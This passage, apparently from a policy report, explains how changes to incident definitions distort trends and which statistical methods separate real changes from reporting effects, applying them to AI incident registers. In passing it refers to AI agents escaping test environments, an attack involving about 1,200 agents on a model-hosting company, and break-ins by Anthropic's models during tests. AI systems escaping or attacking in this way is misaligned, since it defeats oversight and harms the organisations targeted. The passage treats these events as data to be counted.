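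Reclassifying old records gives the most direct comparison if the records contain the information the new definition requires. Even the American death records had small gaps. The later version of the double-coded file, described in Miniño and Anderson's *Documentation for the Public Use Multiple Cause of Death File*, includes 2,318,212 deaths, but 21,290 of them (0.9%) have no usable codes under the tenth revision. Some of the computer files needed for coding were missing, and others still held a provisional or wrong cause of death that officials had since corrected elsewhere.

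Losing 0.9% of the records does little damage when there are millions, but losing one of five AI incidents could change the result by 20%. Developers may delete their logs after a few months, so the regulator needs its own copy of the facts behind each report, including any later corrections. The regulator could use AI to reclassify thousands of old descriptions cheaply, but the same version should classify the old and new records, because differences between versions could affect the comparison.

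The hardest case is a revision that stops the collection of evidence that the old definition requires, as the Lyme disease revision did for symptoms in high-incidence states. Analysts can still apply the new definition to earlier years if the records contain the necessary evidence, but they cannot apply the old definition to later years. A regulator that wants to drop a burdensome question should keep asking it for a random sample of reports so that it can estimate the count under the old definition.

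Marking a break takes little effort and is always worthwhile, but a line on a chart is lost when someone copies the numbers into a spreadsheet, so the definition's version number should appear in a column beside each figure. A useful break notice would give the date of the change, list the criteria added or removed, and state whether the authority expects the count to rise or fall. If the authority has classified any incidents under both definitions, the notice should include both counts and the ratio, so that readers can see how many events the ratio is based on.

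### When a break is worth accepting

All these tools are useful only if the old series is worth continuing, which is sometimes doubtful. In the FBI's detailed records for 2013, 11,256 of the 38,250 rape offences, or 29%, fell outside the old definition, including every rape of a man. Keeping the series perfectly comparable would have meant continuing to leave them out. The new definition made the figures harder to compare for a few years, but it let officials see crimes that had been missing from the main statistics.

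Revising a classification can take a lot of work, even when the revision is clearly right. Implementing the tenth revision of the ICD in the United States took a team of doctors, statisticians, programmers and others seven years. Anderson and colleagues still call periodic revision essential, because a classification has to keep up with medical knowledge and with other countries.

An AI regulator has the strongest case for a break in its data series when the old definition covers almost none of the serious incidents that keep happening. A series of zeros is comparable over time, but it can't show whether more agents are breaking out of their test environments. California may be close to this position, so it would lose little by widening its definition.

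If incidents have risen for three years, a government or industry group that dislikes the trend could also propose a new definition so that new counts can't be compared with earlier ones. The new definition might still be better, so the motive isn't a good reason to reject it. The regulator can reduce suspicion by announcing the change before anyone knows the year's figures, and by publishing counts under both definitions for at least the first few years.

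How long to continue the old count depends on how much work it takes. By 2019, the FBI's national table had seven years of figures under both definitions, enough to show that the two trends were similar. After that, most readers had less use for the old column. With criterion fields, the old count takes only a short calculation, so the regulator could move it from the front page to a data file instead of stopping it.

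### What a regulator can publish

If both counts are published, readers can subtract one from the other. If California reported three incidents under the old definition and four under a wider one, readers could use a news story about an escaped agent to work out which company had the extra incident. Criterion fields reveal even more, because a row describing an internal test, about 1,200 agents and an attack on a company that hosts AI models would identify the Hugging Face incident without naming anyone.

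Removing names is not enough to protect sensitive information. Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered such information from data that organisations had tried to protect by replacing names or combining records. The regulator should keep the individual rows private and publish only totals under each definition.

When totals are very small, the usual methods of protecting privacy can also obscure the trend. If the regulator rounds every count to the nearest five, three incidents in one year and seven in the next would both appear as five, hiding the increase. Replacing small numbers with "fewer than five" has the same problem, and it may not even conceal the number. If the total is 12 and one of two categories has nine incidents, readers can work out that the other has three.

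Combining several years protects companies better but makes the series slower to show changes. If incidents double from four a year to eight, the three-year total rises by only a third in the first year, from 12 to 16.

Privacy checks can also affect counts. In England's new system, a report that contains identifying details doesn't appear in the data until it has been anonymised, according to NHS England. If an update adds such details, the data show the previous version until the update has been anonymised. A shortage of staff to anonymise reports could therefore make recent incidents look fewer or less serious. An AI regulator should add each incident to the total straight away and hold back only the description.

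Some companies will agree to wider disclosure, particularly when they have already described an incident in public. The regulator can't rely on this, since companies are more likely to agree when the facts make them look good. A better check would be to have an independent statistician, bound by confidentiality, apply both definitions to the full records every year. The statistician could publicly confirm the direction of the trend, or say that the numbers are too small to show one, without releasing details that identify a company.

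## Telling a real change from a reporting change

Several reporting effects usually act on a series at once, and correcting only one can leave a trend as misleading as the raw one. In the invented register below, AI systems cause 40 events every year that do actual harm and meet the original definition (core events). Companies report a growing share of these for three years, then a smaller share as they tire of filing. The first two years also include a backlog of events from before the register launched. In year 4 the authority adds near misses to the definition, and companies also report some near misses from earlier years.

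| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core events | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Completeness | 50% | 70% | 80% | 70% | 60% |
| Core reports | 20 | 28 | 32 | 28 | 24 |
| Launch backlog | 30 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Near misses from the same year | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Old near misses | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| **Published total** | **50** | **34** | **32** | **73** | **54** |

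Someone who saw only the published totals would think that incidents fell by about a third, more than doubled in year 4 and then fell by a quarter. A minister might credit the mandate with the early fall and blame a new model for the spike. An analyst can undo the effects in three steps:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published total | 50 | 34 | 32 | 73 | 54 |
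| Remove old events | 20 | 28 | 32 | 58 | 54 |
| Remove near misses | 20 | 28 | 32 | 28 | 24 |
| Divide by completeness | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Removing the old events makes the trend look worse, because reports now almost triple between years 1 and 4. Removing the near misses as well leaves a rise of 60% followed by a fall of 25%, as if the industry had begun to control a growing danger. Only the last step, dividing by completeness, shows that nothing changed. It has to come last because the completeness figures apply only to core events. Doing it any earlier, by dividing year 5's 54 reports by 60%, would wrongly give 90 events.

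The first two steps need only the event date and whether anyone was harmed, both of which are on the reporting form. The third needs an estimate of completeness, for example from an audit, and that estimate will be rough. If an audit put year 5's completeness between 45% and 75%, the number of core events could be anywhere from 32 to 53.

Health officials in Nova Scotia, Canada, had no such estimate when they changed their definition of Lyme disease. Since January 2023, the province has confirmed cases on laboratory evidence alone. *Changing case definition* (Nsitem, Cram and colleagues, 2026) applied both definitions to the years 2018 to 2022. The old definition gave 1,745 confirmed cases and no clear trend, while the new one gave 4,238 and a clear rise.

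The old count probably missed a growing share of cases, because nurses had less time to follow up positive tests during the pandemic and follow-up never fully recovered. The new count has problems too, because doctors ordered more tests over the period and the laboratory adopted a test in April 2021 that was about 25% more sensitive to early infection. When Nsitem and colleagues adjusted for the new test, the rise was smaller but remained. They did not adjust for the growth in testing. Infections probably increased, but neither count shows by how much.

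### Interrupted time series

When an authority has many months of data before and after a change, it can estimate the size of the break statistically. Interrupted time series analysis fits a trend to the months before the change, extends it forward and measures how far the later months depart from it. For a change of definition, the model can be written as:

**reports in month t = β₀ + β₁ × t + β₂ × after + β₃ × months since change + β₄ × launch + error**

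- **β₀** is the level at the start of the series, when t is 0.
- **β₁** is the monthly increase or decrease before the change.
- **after** is 0 before the change and 1 from then on, so β₂ is the lasting jump in level.
- **months since change** is 0 up to and including the first month under the new definition, then 1, 2, 3 and so on. β₃ is therefore the change in slope.
- **launch** represents a temporary surge. It might be 3, 2 and 1 in the first three months under the new definition and 0 in every other month. β₄ sets the size of the surge.
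- **error** is the variation that the other terms don't explain.

Suppose an authority receives 10 reports a month for a year. A wider definition then permanently adds 5 a month, and a backlog adds 9, 6 and 3 in the first three months. The model recovers these figures exactly, with a jump of 5, no change in slope and a β₄ of 3. Without the launch term, fitting the model to a year of data after the change gives a jump of nearly 10 followed by a decline of 0.6 reports a month, so the fading backlog would look like a steady improvement in safety.

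Analysts should choose the shape of the launch term before they see the data. *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions* (Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini, 2016) warns that picking the shape that fits best makes it easier to mistake random variation for an effect. If reports include event dates, the authority can avoid this problem by removing the old events.

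For counts, analysts often use a Poisson version of the model. It uses the logarithm of the expected count and includes the logarithm of exposure, so the terms describe rates instead of totals and a jump multiplies the rate. Lopez Bernal and colleagues use this version to estimate that hospital admissions for acute heart problems fell by 11% after Italy banned smoking in public places in 2005. They had 59 months of data with 600 to 1,100 admissions a month, far more than the number of AI incident reports California is likely to receive.

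The basic Poisson model also assumes that the counts vary about as much as they would if the events were independent. Counts vary more when incidents arrive in batches, so the analyst has to widen the margins of error. Neighbouring months may resemble each other, for instance because companies close for the same holidays, and ignoring this can make an estimate look more certain than it is.

### A break in Colorado's head injuries

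In *Interrupted time series design*, De Crescenzo, Gabella and Johnson (2021) applied this method to a change in surveillance, using visits to Colorado emergency departments for traumatic brain injury from 2012 to 2017. In October 2015, American hospitals adopted new diagnosis codes, and CDC proposed a new definition of brain injury to go with them. It left out "unspecified injury of head", which the old definition had included.

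Colorado's monthly rate rose from 55.6 visits per 100,000 people in January 2012 to 70.3 in September 2015, then dropped to 29.3 in October. After that, the rate rose by 0.04 a month, compared with 0.33 before. A health official who saw only the new trend could have concluded that the state's problem was much smaller and had almost stopped growing.

The team then put the missing code back into the later months and ran the model again. The jump disappeared, which makes sense because unspecified head injuries had made up 62% of the visits in the first nine months of 2015. But the slope did not fully recover. It was 0.12 a month after the change, and the team could not establish why it was still lower than before.

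The regression measured the size of the fall, but size alone could not show whether the new codes or the new definition was responsible, because both took effect on the same day. The team identified the cause with a recount, which was possible because hospitals had gone on recording the excluded diagnosis.

This doesn't mean the old definition was better. In a 2003 study of one large urban hospital, only 20% of the visits coded as unspecified head injury met the clinical definition of a brain injury. The old trend was continuous, but it may have included many patients who didn't have a brain injury.

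### When a definition and a model change in the same month

Suppose a regulator widens its definition in the same month that a developer releases a popular new agent, and reports jump by 12 a month. *The performance of interrupted time series designs*, a study of school closures, gives a version of the regression with a separate 0-or-1 variable for each of two events. Here both variables would be 0 before that month and 1 from then on. Because they are identical, the regression can estimate only the combined effect of the two events. The wider definition might have added all 12 reports, or it might have added 7 and the release 5. It might even have added 20, if the new agent was safer and reduced reports by 8. Ten more years of data would not help, because the variables would still be identical.

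A short gap between the events helps only a little. If the release came three months after the new definition, those three months would be the only direct evidence of the definition's separate effect. At 10 reports a month, chance alone would typically move the three-month average by nearly 2 reports, and any launch surge would fall in the same months.

Reporting changes are likely to coincide with other changes. *Standards of Evidence for Efficacy, Effectiveness, and Scale-up Research in Prevention Science* notes that broad reforms often follow highly publicised incidents, and that several may take effect at about the same time. After the Hugging Face attack, California began to reconsider its definition of an incident while developers searched old records and improved their monitoring. Any jump in reported incidents in 2027 could therefore come from a new definition, the record searches,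 better monitoring and more capable agents, all at once.

The best remedy is to classify the new reports under the old definition too, as the Colorado team did. If the count under the old definition stays level while the total jumps by 12, the wider definition accounts for the jump. If the count under the old definition also jumps, the analyst still has to determine whether the new agent or a change in how fully companies report caused the increase.

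Splitting the reports by model can help with that decision. A jump only in reports about the new agent suggests that the release caused it, while a jump that also includes older models suggests a change in reporting. Because customers will be moving from the old models to the new one, the analyst also needs usage figures for each.

Publicity is easier to include in the regression because analysts can measure it. Abraham and colleagues did this for 296 deepfake incidents from the AI Incident Database, using worldwide Google searches for "deepfake" and their estimate of how widely the software had spread. Raw counts surged in 2023, but the adjusted series shifted upwards in March 2022. Because a real increase in incidents also leads people to search for deepfakes, treating all public interest as a distortion may hide part of that increase.

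*Effectiveness of brief interventions* reproduces a checklist for interrupted time series from the Cochrane group that reviews studies of how health services work. Reviewers use it to check, among other things, whether the change being studied was independent of other changes and unlikely to affect data collection. A new incident definition always fails the second test because it is meant to change what people report. An analyst therefore can't use a jump in reports when the definition changes as evidence about safety without other information.

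### Comparing with something that did not change

A comparison group whose reporting rules stayed the same can help distinguish a real change from a reporting change. If an outside event such as a new model raised the number of incidents, reports should rise in that group too.

Suppose California and New York each receive 8 reports in 2027 under similar definitions. California widens its definition in January 2028 and receives 20 reports that year, while New York keeps its definition and receives 12. New York's figure suggests that California would have had about 12 reports without the change. The wider definition then accounts for the other 8. Economists call this calculation difference in differences:

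**effect of the change = (20 − 8) − (12 − 8) = 8**

Comparing the two states assumes that both would otherwise have followed the same trend. That assumption is more plausible for AI incidents than for most diseases, because the same few developers file reports in both states, often about the same events.

Park, Bilinski and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in Maternal, Fetal, and Infant Mortality in the US, 2000-2023*, used this approach on a much larger scale. American states had added a checkbox to death certificates, in different years, asking whether a woman had been pregnant, so the team could compare states that had just added it with states that had not yet done so. The checkbox raised recorded maternal deaths by an estimated 6.8 per 100,000 live births, or 66% of the national increase from 2000 to 2019. The 95% interval for that share was wide, from 14% to 117%. At the upper end, maternal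 deaths would have fallen slightly without the checkbox.

The checkbox mainly affected deaths with vaguely described causes. When Park and colleagues excluded these deaths, the rate stayed between about 7 and 10 from 2000 to 2020, while the full rate rose from 9.7 to 23.4. In 2021 the narrower rate jumped to 18.9. Since the checkbox had little effect on the remaining deaths, the jump is strong evidence of a real increase, which the team attributes to the pandemic.

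A series can become usable again once everyone has adopted a reporting change. Park and colleagues judged that the standard measure of maternal death could again show trends from 2016, because all the measures in their study moved in similar ways from that year.

AI regulators could compare categories too. If California widened only its definition of loss of control, the definition of model-weight theft would stay the same. A rise in loss-of-control reports alone would then suggest that the new definition caused it, although publicity about escaping agents could produce the same pattern. If a new rule applies only to some firms, such as those above a revenue threshold, regulators can compare them with the firms it doesn't cover.

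### How comparisons go wrong

A comparison group is useful only if the change being studied doesn't affect it. In *Effects on incident reporting after educating residents in patient safety*, a hospital trained some of its junior doctors, and incident reports from junior doctors rose from 19 to 44 in the eight months after the first course began. In questionnaires, a control group reported no change, which suggests that the training caused the rise. But the increase was not limited to those who took the course, so a comparison with untrained colleagues at the same hospital would have underestimated the effect.

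The same could happen between states, because monitors built for California's wider definition would probably also detect incidents that must be reported in New York. If New York's count rises from 8 to 12 for that reason, subtracting its increase from California's removes part of the effect the analyst is trying to measure.

The comparison group's rules may also have changed. Lyme disease reports rose by 72.9% in 2022 in the high-incidence states and by 10.0% elsewhere, according to Kugeler and colleagues. But the definition became stricter in the other states that year, so the 63-point difference can't be attributed to the laboratory rule alone.

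Even so, a flawed comparison is often better than none. *How Do You Know Which Health Care Effectiveness Research You Can Trust?* describes a trial in which respected doctors encouraged colleagues to use better drugs for heart attacks. Use of the drugs improved in both the programme's hospitals and the control hospitals. Without the control hospitals, the researchers might have credited the programme with a change that was already happening.

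With long series, an analyst can subtract the comparison series from the main one each month and look for a break in the difference. In *Are We in Control?*, Manca, Mackay and Lewsey (2026) tested several ways of using a control on simulated data and found this one among the most reliable, especially when the model also allowed the difference to follow a curve over time. They also found that tests often fail to detect that two series were already drifting apart before the change. Their shortest simulated series had 24 points, which would require 24 years of California's annual summaries or two years of monthly counts, most of them probably zero.

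Analysts can also check a result by repeating the analysis with a false date for the change. *The health impact of Scotland's Baby Box Scheme* moved the start of the scheme by 8, 16, 24 and 48 weeks in each direction. A real effect should weaken as the false date moves further from the true one. If an AI regulator found an equally large break three months before its definition changed, it would have to look for another cause. The Baby Box study also examined smoking during pregnancy, which the scheme should not have affected.

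Reports can also be compared with a second record of the same events. In South Korea, doctors notify the authorities of infectious diseases and also claim payment from the national health insurer. Nearly every treated case produces a claim, so *Complementing conventional infectious disease surveillance with national health insurance claims data* divides the number of notified cases by the number of claimed cases. A real outbreak raises both numbers and leaves the ratio about the same, so a change in the ratio points to a change in reporting, provided that diagnoses are equally accurate in both sources. Claims under AI liability policies might one day allow a similar check, though insurers would have to keep covering the same kinds of loss.

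### Small counts

Chance may be enough to explain a change when there are only a few incidents. Suppose reports rise from 3 one year to 8 the next, while exposure and completeness stay the same. If the underlying rate hasn't changed and the incidents are independent, each of the 11 incidents was equally likely to fall in either year. The probability that at least 8 fall in the second year is then the same as that of getting at least 8 heads in 11 tosses of a fair coin, about 11%.

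There are 2,048 possible sequences of 11 tosses. Of these, 165 contain exactly 8 heads, 55 contain 9, 11 contain 10, and one contains 11:

**(165 + 55 + 11 + 1) ÷ 2,048 = 232 ÷ 2,048 = 0.11**

If the rate had not changed, a rise at least this large would therefore happen by chance about one time in nine. This one-sided probability counts only rises, and including equally large falls doubles it to 0.23. Neither figure is the probability that the rate stayed the same, which also depends on what else the regulator knows.

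If the use of AI doubled between the two years, each incident would have a two-in-three chance of falling in the second year. The probability of 8 or more of the 11 incidents falling in that year would then be 0.47, so the rise would be no evidence of a higher incident rate. With ten times as many incidents and unchanged use, a rise from 30 to 80 would happen by chance less than once in 100,000 times.

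The evidence of a real increase is even weaker when several incidents come from one model. Suppose 5 of the 8 incidents in the second year share a fault in one model and the others are unrelated. That leaves 3 independent faults in the first year and 4 in the second. Seven coin tosses give 4 or more heads half the time, so the probability of seeing such an increase by chance rises from 0.11 to 0.5. Counting the four break-ins by Anthropic's models separately would cause this problem, since all four happened in tests with the same misconfiguration.

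Regulators should publish both the number of distinct faults and the number of incidents. The number of faults is not enough on its own, because a fault that harms five organisations is worse than one that harms a single organisation.

A high probability doesn't mean that nothing changed, either. If the expected number of incidents doubled from 4 a year to 8, this test would give a result below the usual 5% cut-off only about one time in five, so summarizing such data as "no significant increase" would be misleading.

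Testing many categories makes false alarms more likely. With ten independent categories, each tested at a 5% cut-off, the chance of at least one false alarm can reach 40%. The regulator should choose its main measure before the year's reports arrive and treat surprises in other categories as reasons to investigate. A low p-value makes chance a less likely explanation for a rise, but it can't show whether systems became more dangerous or reporting became more diligent.

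### What to publish beside the headline number

The table shows a hypothetical year 4 annual report for the register from the start of this section. The ranges, faults and agent hours are also invented.

| | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Published total | 32 | 73 |
| Events from earlier years | 0 | 15 |
| Near misses from this year | not collected | 30 |
| Core reports | 32 | 28 |
| Distinct faults behind the core reports | 20 | 19 |
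| Estimated completeness | 80% (65% to 90%) | 70% (55% to 85%) |
| Estimated core events | 40 (36 to 49) | 40 (33 to 51) |
| Firms that filed or sent a nil return | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Agent hours (year 3 = 100) | 100 | 180 |
| Definition | Version 1 | Version 2 |

The headline total more than doubled, but the best estimate is that the same number of harmful events occurred in both years. Since agent hours grew by 80%, harmful events per agent hour fell by about 44% on that estimate. The number of people and organisations harmed may matter more to the public than the rate, so the report should give both.

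Below the table, the authority should list what changed during the year and when, including definitions, guidance, reporting software and monitoring, as well as any major model releases and widely publicised incidents. It should also publish updated counts for earlier years, any nowcast for recent months, and the comparability ratio if it has calculated one. A state with only three or four incidents may have to leave out some rows to avoid identifying companies, but it can usually still say whether each correction raised or lowered the total.

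### Wording a finding

*The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites counts of 149, 233 and 362 AI incidents for 2023 to 2025 from Stanford's AI Index under the heading "The Acceleration of Documented Harm". It argues that the rise signals a widening gap between how fast companies deploy AI and how well anyone can assure its safety. The growth is far too large to be chance, but the counts alone can't establish a widening gap, because greater use of AI and more attention to incidents would also raise them. The paper says the counts are severe underestimates, but they can show the trend in incidents only if the share missed each year stayed about the same.

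The distortions can also affect incident counts in opposite directions. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that public interest in AI brings more reports into the AI Incident Database, while incidents that have become routine may attract less coverage. Companies that invest more in detection also disclose more violations. A careful analyst would report that documented incidents more than doubled, but that the data do not show how much of the increase came from more harm.

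*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, tells readers that its counts are of reported incidents and not of distinct failures. That is a good caveat, but it comes in the limitations section, where journalists may never see it. The explanation should be in the same sentence as the number, or the next one. For year 4 of the register, the authority might write:

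Companies reported 73 incidents, up from 32. Of the 73, 15 happened in earlier years and 30 were near misses, which companies did not previously have to report. That left 28 reports of harm, down from 32, but reporting may also have become less complete. On this evidence, the number of harmful events could have fallen by a third or risen by about 40%.

The last sentence uses the extremes of both ranges (49 to 33, and 36 to 51). It is more useful than "the trend is uncertain" because readers can see how large a change the authority might have missed.

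Other situations need different wording:

| Evidence | Suitable wording |
|---|---|
| Core reports rise sharply while completeness, use and definitions stay steady | "Harmful incidents probably became more frequent." |
| The total rises, but the count under the old definition does not | "The increase in reports comes from the wider definition." |
| A new definition and a major release come in the same month | "Reports rose by 12 a month after both changes. The data cannot show how much each contributed." |
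| Reports rise from 3 to 8 | "Reports rose from 3 to 8. A rise this large would happen by chance about one time in nine if the rate had not changed." |

CDC wrote at the top of its paper on the 2022 Lyme figures that the increase "likely reflects changes in surveillance methods rather than change in disease risk". The Associated Press also attributed the rise to a change in reporting in the full headline of its story, *Lyme disease case counts in the US rose by almost 70%* (Stobbe, 2024). One headline doesn't prove that clear wording always works, but journalists can hardly include an explanation that the agency hasn't given.

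CDC could say "likely" because it knew how the states' methods had changed and where the increases were largest. An AI regulator without such evidence shouldn't use the same wording to calm the public. It should say that it can't tell the explanations apart, identify the data it needs to do so, such as an audit of the developers' logs, and say when it expects to have them.
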